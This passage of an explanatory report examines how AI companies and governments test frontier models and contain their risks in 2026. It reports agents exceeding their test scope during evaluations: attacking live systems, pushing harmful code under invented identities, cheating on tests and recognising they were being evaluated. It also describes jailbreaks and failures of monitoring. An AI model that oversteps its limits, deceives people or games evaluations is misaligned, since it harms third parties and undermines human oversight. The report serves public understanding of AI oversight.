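The two men's statements count against the idea that Anthropic's warnings are insincere, because someone selling its products would have little reason to admit that the company has no plan. They do not show that the fear changes what Anthropic does. People can be frightened of a technology and still build it quickly, especially if they think a rival would be worse. Coxon described something close to this when he told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

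Although Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he testified that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Four months is a short time in which to see such a compromise, but he had no obvious reason to protect the company.

An earlier resignation suggests the opposite. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". He was describing the general working climate, so his account is hard to check against any particular release.

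#### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its protections. His main objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that this method guarantees occasional failures and that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

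Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

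His account fits OpenAI's two pauses. Each came after agents had done something they should not have, and OpenAI then improved its protections, which is trial and error at a real cost. It fits the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because OpenAI acted before release.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are real, and OpenAI has documented some of them in detail. But it adopted them after a failure, and Robinson's criticism of the company's culture was that such improvements always come afterwards.

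#### Whether safety staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in an 8 October essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice makes most sense if safety staff have little power, because their presence then mainly makes a company look respectable.

The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Robinson wrote a dozen launch reports and concluded that the process was not careful enough. Yet researchers inside the company raised the concerns that delayed Astra, and outsiders would not have had the model in time to raise them. If the most worried people left, a company would probably find fewer reasons to stop. Their departure would also put pressure on the company, because experienced researchers are hard to replace, but only if enough of them left at once.

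Testimony from both groups is biased, because those who leave tend to be the unhappiest and those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. Statements against the speaker's apparent interest are therefore stronger evidence, such as Hubinger's about the missing plan and Coxon's about Anthropic's conduct.

### Less time for testing

Commercial pressure can weaken safety work without any tests being cancelled, if a company releases models more often and leaves less time before each launch. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, published by aidatumpoint, quotes a July memo by Chen, OpenAI's research chief. He wrote that the company was training models at a much faster pace and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", and gave this as a reason why the demands on safety were growing.

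Some outside testers gave a similar account in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July, saying they now had far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model with capped usage, so they reached the cap before they could finish a large evaluation. Axios does not say how many testers complained or which companies they meant, but Chen's memo makes it plausible that these limits were widespread.

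Two or three days may be enough to repeat a standard set of questions, but it is too short to investigate a surprising answer. Surprising answers are becoming more common because models increasingly recognise tests and cheat on them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to work out how a model that detects it is being watched would behave unobserved.

Evaluators are also in a weak position to demand more time. Companies give them access voluntarily, and an evaluator who complains too much may not get access to the next model. As Chan put it, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to both the short deadlines and the limited access.

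Better tests are also becoming expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, built around serious software flaws that nobody had published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, with the Russian and North Korean governments among the rival bidders. When he raised the problem with one frontier company, it suggested letting its model search the open internet for new flaws, which would have saved money but exposed real systems to the model. Axios published the story a week after news of the Hugging Face break-in.

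The pressure also affects checks inside the companies, as Anthropic's backlog of training environments showed in the spring. Interconnects, an AI researcher's blog, likewise says companies don't watch their models closely enough because competition is so frenetic.

Even with more time before a launch, testing could come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that harm can now begin before public release, because a misaligned model can do damage during training or internal tests. The July break-ins, which all happened during tests, support his argument. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to start during training, when a bad result would interrupt a far more expensive process than a product launch.

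## How does government-run testing work?

In the United States and Britain, companies choose whether to let the government test a model before release. Government testers therefore depend on the companies' cooperation, as do the private evaluators who complained in July of having only days to test a new model. But governments have legal powers that private evaluators lack. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used one, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models.

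### How a model becomes "covered"

President Trump set up the main US process on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Anthropic had caused alarm in Washington in April by limiting the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft of the order would have made companies submit to a 90-day review before release. Trump rejected it on 21 May because he was concerned that it could weaken America's lead in AI, The Next Web reported.

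The signed order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A model whose developer takes part goes through these steps:

1. While the model is still in development, the company asks the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Government staff measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether the model is covered. The director consults the White House's cyber and science advisers, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Pentagon.
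3. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
4. The company and the government choose those partners together. They are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
5. The company releases the model when it chooses.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still comply with the order. The period ends when the first trusted partners receive the model, which may be before public release, although press reports often describe public release as the end.

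The government does not approve or reject the model at any point. Under the order, the testing section cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If the NSA found that a model could break into power stations, the order would not allow it to stop the release. The NSA could warn the company, help choose who gets the model first, or ask another agency to use a different law.

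In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways the voluntary process could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the problem. The order also provided no new money for the work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA is well qualified for the job because it knows more than any company about how states attack networks. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to the agency as well as dangerous. A second assessor with the right clearances would help with both problems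 but would use up some of the 30 days.

The NSA wants access to more AI models than it has now. DiMolfetta reported in August 2026 that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### A seven-page framework that the public cannot read

The order gave officials until 1 August to work out the details with the companies. The White House said it met the deadline but refused to publish the resulting framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with a selected group of companies that also included Microsoft, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

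Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios. They said it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. The officials encouraged companies to submit nearly final models instead of early versions.

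The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. There is a practical case for this after release, because the weights can't be recalled once thousands of people have copied them. The case is much weaker before release, because that is a company's only chance to find a serious problem in an open model, whereas it can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it later.

Companies outside the meeting had reason to worry too. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Early access to a leading model is commercially valuable, so a secret list lets officials favour some businesses over others.

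Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. This overstates what the order does, since companies remain free to release a model. The description is more accurate for the trusted-partner list, which the government helps choose.

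The government first released records in September, totalling 132 pages. Officials had blacked out nearly all of the substance, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government withheld all the other records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this came after the two sides had reached an agreement in September. The government had to list the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list.

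| Withheld record | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information; internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential customer lists |

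Officials were clearing partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. The messages show that the process was in use, but not which models went through it or what the tests found.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework appear inconsistent. In August, a White House official told Axios that the framework was unclassified but that this did not oblige the government to broadcast it. In October, the government claimed a national security exemption that applies only to classified information. Officials may have classified the document in the meantime, or the exemption may cover only parts of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim.

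The benchmark is kept secret for good reason, since companies could game it if they saw it and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA. This does not justify secrecy about the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews or the rules for choosing partners.

### CAISI's role

The order does not name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the process, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

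CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions let testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

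CAISI also tests safeguards and the software around a model. In 2025 it found two flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said that the attack worked about half the time and that it fixed the flaws within one business day. No law required OpenAI to act. But the fix was cheap, and there is no public case yet of CAISI asking for something expensive under the agreements.

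The public sees little of this work. The Congressional Research Service says the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models, which it can download without permission. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it used for comparison. This result is useful, but CAISI has a mandate to promote American AI, which gave it a reason to publish the result, and readers cannot compare it with CAISI's full results on unreleased American models.

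### UK AISI's tests and the dispute over who goes first

The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as part of the British government's science and technology department. It usually accesses closed models through the companies' servers, so it does not hold the weights.

The institute's testers start with large sets of questions and short tasks that software can score automatically. They then give the model tools and set it longer tasks inside a sandbox, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Specialists also try to get around the model's safeguards by hand. For some biological risks, the institute has studied whether people with little training do better at laboratory work when an AI model helps them. These studies are slower than question sets but closer to the real danger.

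UK AISI has released Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, so others can check or reuse the method. It publishes some results by model and others only as trends, without naming the models. Leaving out the names protects its relationship with the companies but prevents customers from comparing products. By the end of 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 models and had found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined. But this was getting harder. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

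In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

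The request harms the public more than a change in testing order might suggest. UK AISI can buy access to a released model, but its most useful tests need versions without safeguards, and a company can act on the results most easily before launch. If the US review takes up most of the time before launch, UK AISI, which publishes results, will have little time left to test after US testers who keep theirs secret. American officials do have a reason to test first, since a model might reveal weaknesses in US government systems. That would justify a short head start, or testing at the same time under an agreement to withhold certain findings.

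### Where national laboratories kept the models

Outside testers cannot replace the government in testing for nuclear weapons risks, because judging whether an answer is dangerous takes classified knowledge. Anthropic has worked on this since April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic put a copy of Claude in a top-secret environment on Amazon's cloud service for classified work, which the department already used. NNSA staff could question the model there about subjects they could not discuss with the company. The model's weights were therefore in a government environment run by a contractor, separate from the systems that serve Anthropic's customers.

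Because the NNSA could not share its questions and the correct answers, it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about, say, nuclear power or medicine. This let Anthropic benefit from the agency's secret knowledge without receiving it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts. The filter caught about 95% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic also used the filter on real conversations, where it is probably less accurate because real users are less predictable than artificial prompts.

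Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, mostly uses OpenAI's models rather than testing them. Under an agreement announced in January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models runs on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Venado later moved to a classified network, where it cannot send questions to OpenAI's servers, so the laboratory has to hold the model's weights itself. In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos also began a project to test whether GPT-4o could help people carry out biological laboratory tasks.

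Los Alamos, a government body, guards a frontier company's weights on its own machines, though only a limited number of vetted scientists can use the model. The review under the executive order may create more government-held copies of model weights, if the "high-security environments" that Axios describes belong to the government. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

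### What the tests have found

In an evaluation published in April 2026, UK AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated corporate network. The attack required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercises at that level before April 2025.

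Mythos succeeded in three of only ten attempts, so if the attempts were independent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulated network also had no staff defending it and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so UK AISI would not say that Mythos could defeat a well-defended organisation. However, an attacker can run the model many times. Even at a 7% success rate, 30 independent attempts would have an almost 90% chance of producing at least one success.

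The evaluation gave outsiders a way to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos, because an institute with nothing to sell found that the model's abilities were real. It did not cause Anthropic to limit access to the model, since the company had already done so.

In November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for attacks. The systems' safeguards failed to prevent this, and the GAO judged the plans viable, according to Dille (2026) in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*.

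The GAO's finding bears more directly than UK AISI's on what a member of the public could get from a chatbot today, because it concerns what safeguards let through rather than what a model can do. It is also a poor result for every company tested. But a viable plan may add little to what a determined person could find elsewhere. To measure the added danger, investigators would have to compare people who had a chatbot with similar people who had only a search engine.

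### What government tests miss

The executive order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never reach the classified threshold. The framework's reference to "national security risks" may be broader, but outsiders cannot tell. CAISI and the NNSA examine some of the other dangers under separate arrangements, and UK AISI also studies whether models might escape human control. None of those results has a defined role in the NSA director's decision.

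Government testers also see a model late. American officials asked for versions close to release, which makes sense for testing what customers will get. But most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A company could use such a model internally for months and have no reason under the framework to submit it. The order lets a company ask about a model still in development, but the trigger for access is a planned release to trusted partners.

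A government test of a model also provides very little information about the company's own security. Under the order, agencies must protect a model while they have access to it, including against their own insiders. They do not have to check whether the company's copy is secure, although National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, signed three days later, directs them to help companies secure their data centres. An agency could therefore review a model in a top-secret facility even if a foreign state had already broken into the company servers that store it.

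### How the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing under its testing section, but the department acted under a different law. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

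The legal basis was export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That section lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that matter to national security. The letter applied even inside Anthropic's own offices because American export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country.

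Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. To serve only Americans, it would have needed to know every user's nationality, which most online services don't know. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other developers to consider whether they could check their users' nationality.

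Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. Anthropic and the department had worked on the problem together while the controls were in place. Anthropic added guardrails to Fable 5 that blocked some hacking questions and passed them to a less capable model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

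The case shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market within hours if it is willing to use export law, and can get changes to the model's safeguards in return for letting it back. No public institute has done anything comparable.

An export rule is a poor way to act on a safety test, though. The government published no test result or threshold that another company could use to predict when it would receive the same letter. An export rule also restricts who receives a technology, so it suits dangers such as theft or foreign hacking better than a model that misbehaves for everyone. In February, the same administration had told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. There is no public evidence that this dispute influenced the June letter, but because the criteria are secret, neither Anthropic nor anyone else can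 rule it out.

The government put milder pressure on OpenAI. Sobhan reported that it asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The request came in the same month as the order to Anthropic, which made it harder to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. Bills before Congress would make testing compulsory, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that members consider how the Anthropic suspension would affect companies' willingness to cooperate. The suspension could lead companies to submit models early to avoid a surprise, or to show the government as little as possible.

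## Do governments do better?

The best public evidence on how carefully governments handle dangerous models in their own tests comes from Britain, where UK AISI had a containment failure in the same month as OpenAI did. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June, but that is weak evidence on this question.

### UK AISI's incident in July 2026

In late July, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks built for hacking exercises. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, AI agents acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

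In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. The agent also contacted strangers directly, and one agent left material online that later agents found and used. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

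Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 was responsible in the other nine, or about one in five of its 43 runs. The rate was one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had no incidents in 44 runs. Anthropic's July review found incidents in only six of 141,006 runs. But UK AISI had given its agents an open internet connection, and some of them built on what earlier agents had left behind, so its figures are weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

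The institute had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the companies' filters against misuse for hacking. No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. The failure was that nothing limited what an agent could do with the connection.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. Later that day they disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

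The response was fast, but the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed them. Unusual traffic triggered the alert, so an agent that used only ordinary websites might have gone unnoticed for longer. Still, three days is shorter than the nine days at OpenAI and the roughly three months for the earliest case in Anthropic's July review. The institute also found the problem itself, whereas in OpenAI's case the victim detected the attack first.

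The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. OpenAI, whose model had misbehaved, says it heard from the institute only the day before publication, which is a long delay.

### What the institute got wrong

UK AISI listed several errors of its own. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. It misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly treated the task as solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. It also never told the agents what they must not do online.

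The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because some agents went beyond the task's limits even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The instructions gave no guidance about the wider internet.

UK AISI ran the July test without live monitoring, although its researchers knew well that models could misbehave in evaluations. In April, it had described an agent that worked out the institute's name and inferred a human operator's identity from inside a sandbox, despite measures meant to prevent this. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the institute published on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action, reported that models cheated in all of the institute's hacking evaluations.

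Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, compared the institute with the companies in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Only the institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet, but he thought all the incidents shared one fault, a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the institute's experiment reasonable practice but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

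The institute had also assumed that models trained to behave well would not need an explicit warning about the internet. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. It advises testers to limit an agent's permissions, use login credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

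### A longer pause than OpenAI's

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work in the week of 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests, with help from the NCSC.

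That pause lasted about two months, whereas OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests after two days in July. The institute had no product launch waiting, so it could more easily stop until the work was done. This is the clearest advantage of a public tester in the July incidents, though OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks.

Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September, during the institute's pause. Even without the American request to withhold those models, the institute could not have run its highest-risk hacking tests on them before launch.

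A public tester also has more freedom to disclose a failure. Irregular, the private company whose faulty test environment affected several developers, published *Addressing Recent Incidents* only after the affected customers had commented publicly, which it said was out of respect for their own processes. Suppliers normally extend this courtesy to customers, but it meant the public first heard about Irregular's error from the companies that pay it.

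In tests it designed and ran itself, UK AISI saw behaviour similar to what the companies disclosed in July. Because the institute had no product to sell, its account also helps to settle a doubt reported by Out-Law, which noted that some commentators had wondered whether the disclosures were stunts to show off powerful models.

### What a classified facility adds against theft

The July incident says little about theft, because UK AISI does not usually hold the weights of closed models. Some American government facilities do. Los Alamos, for instance, runs an OpenAI model on a classified network, using protections that companies can copy only in part:

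- **Cleared staff.** Before people see secrets, government investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts and criminal records. A company can hire someone to do background checks, but it cannot search intelligence files.
- **Separate networks.** A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so a hacker abroad needs an insider, a tampered device or a mistake in how staff transfer data.
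- **Guarded buildings.** Armed guards control who enters, and staff leave phones and other personal devices outside.
- **Counter-intelligence.** Security agencies intercept foreign communications and recruit sources inside foreign services. They may therefore learn of a theft from the thief's side, even if the victim noticed nothing.
- **Criminal penalties.** Someone who passes defence secrets to a foreign government can face life in prison in the United States, and in some cases death. The maximum for stealing a company's trade secrets for a foreign government is 15 years.

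Counter-intelligence may be the largest difference. A company could build a guarded, isolated data centre if it paid for one, but it could not lawfully spy on a foreign intelligence service. Public testers can also benefit from the intelligence that governments gather. CEPA, a Washington think tank, has pointed out that national institutes have access to security information that the companies lack.

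On paper, a classified facility is therefore well ahead of the leading companies, which the blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places at roughly SL3.

### How governments have lost secrets

The security record of government facilities is less impressive than their list of protections. During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The most damaging was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team and passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately gave the Soviets information about the same bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. A British court convicted Fuchs in 1950.

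These were among the most closely held secrets of the war, and both men were allowed to know them. Fences and guards were of little use, because Fuchs could carry what he knew in his head. His case resembles the theft of algorithmic insights more than the theft of model weights. Scientists at Los Alamos also discussed their work across groups because it helped them solve problems faster, and AI researchers like to do the same.

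The NSA, which now decides whether an AI model counts as "covered", lost hacking tools, which are closer to a weights file. From August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools it had obtained from the agency, and criminals and states could then use them. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, spread with the help of one of these tools. Microsoft's president said publicly that the method used in the attack had been stolen from the NSA.

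The US government has never explained how the secret tools got out. They may have come from a classified network, a less protected computer used in an operation, or an employee who took files home. Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor, pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping classified material he had taken home over many years. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers.

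Two later intrusions reached the NNSA, the nuclear agency that tests Claude. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used software from SolarWinds. The Department of Energy said the code had reached only business networks and not affected the NNSA's essential national security work. In July 2025, hackers got in through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint. The department said a very small number of systems were affected, and Bloomberg reported that no classified information was known to be compromised.

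The known cases suggest that separate networks protect secrets better than vetting does. The intruders in 2020 and 2025 reached ordinary office systems, but nothing public indicates that they reached classified ones. In the Manhattan Project, people with authorised access gave the secrets away. For AI, this makes the case for government facilities stronger for protecting model weights than for protecting methods, which a cleared researcher can remember.

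This is a small sample, and governments have reasons to hide their worst losses. The government failures also span eighty years, while the record at AI companies covers only a few, so comparing the two doesn't show that the companies are safer. The government failures show only that moving a model into a classified facility would reduce the risk of theft without removing it.

### Every outside test creates another way in

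Testing can weaken security even when the tester is careful, because it gives more people and computers access to the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert examined this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts and three workshops held in late 2025.

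They divided the risks into seven categories:

- someone steals the model;
- someone reconstructs its abilities from its answers;
- someone tampers with it;
- someone gets around its safeguards;
- a tester exposes information by accident;
- an attacker steals a tester's credentials;
- a tester's access stays open after the work has ended.

The danger depends on how much access testers have. Testers with "black-box" access can only ask a model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access includes the weights and development documents, so a breach could expose the model itself.

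Even black-box access can be valuable to a thief if the tester's version of the model has no safeguards. A stolen customer login gives access to a model that refuses many dangerous requests, while a stolen login from a government tester might give access to one that refuses far fewer. UK AISI tests models with filters off, which makes its results more useful but also makes its credentials more attractive to thieves.

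Attackers have already targeted METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key that let software use public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident gave anyone sensitive information. It called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

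There is no common standard for this kind of access. Some companies are fairly open with outside evaluators, while others give them almost no access to unreleased models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "sufficient access" without specifying how much is enough. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Without a standard, it is also hard to tell a company with a real security concern from one that would prefer not to be examined.

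Google, which supported the RUSI study, would itself have to give testers access. The study did not cover access by government regulators and law enforcement. It explains how testing can expose a model but provides no evidence that government testers control access better or worse than private ones.

Government testing adds the risk of concentrating sensitive information in one place, which the Congressional Research Service warned about. Under Executive Order 14409, agencies may ask companies about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. The order also creates a central clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. A spy who breaks into a shared government system might learn something about several rival companies instead of just one.

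Partnerships between AI companies and national laboratories have a related weakness. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that classified nuclear networks are isolated, though not immune to attack, while the research systems around them are often less restricted. If AI companies' data is stored in those outer systems, a hacker looking for commercial secrets might also find information related to nuclear work. The 2020 and 2025 intrusions fit this concern, since both reached the outer systems.

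Such a break-in could also cause a diplomatic crisis. American officials might mistake commercial spying for preparation to attack nuclear systems and respond more harshly. CSIS thinks this risk may deter some attackers. Others would probably turn to partners with weaker protection. The Chinese state-linked group Silk Typhoon has done this, using stolen keys and cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

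Much of this exposure is avoidable. A tester can use a model through the company's servers without receiving a copy, and access can expire when the test ends. But a test of the model's outputs alone misses problems that show up only in its internal workings. Thorough testing therefore requires deeper access, which increases the security risk whichever organisation does the testing.

### UK AISI depends on permission

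*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill.

It also depends on the US government's tolerance. By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed its September request that companies hold back new models from the institute, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on a Telegraph report. The reversal lets companies cooperate again but gives the institute no right to a model, so a company could still decline. The administration could also change its mind again.

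The UK AISI has not asked for stronger powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, but wants to help the industry agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards. This approach may help keep companies cooperative, but it leaves the institute with less power over a release than a company's own safety staff can have. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas no UK AISI finding is publicly known to have blocked a launch.

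### The comparison so far

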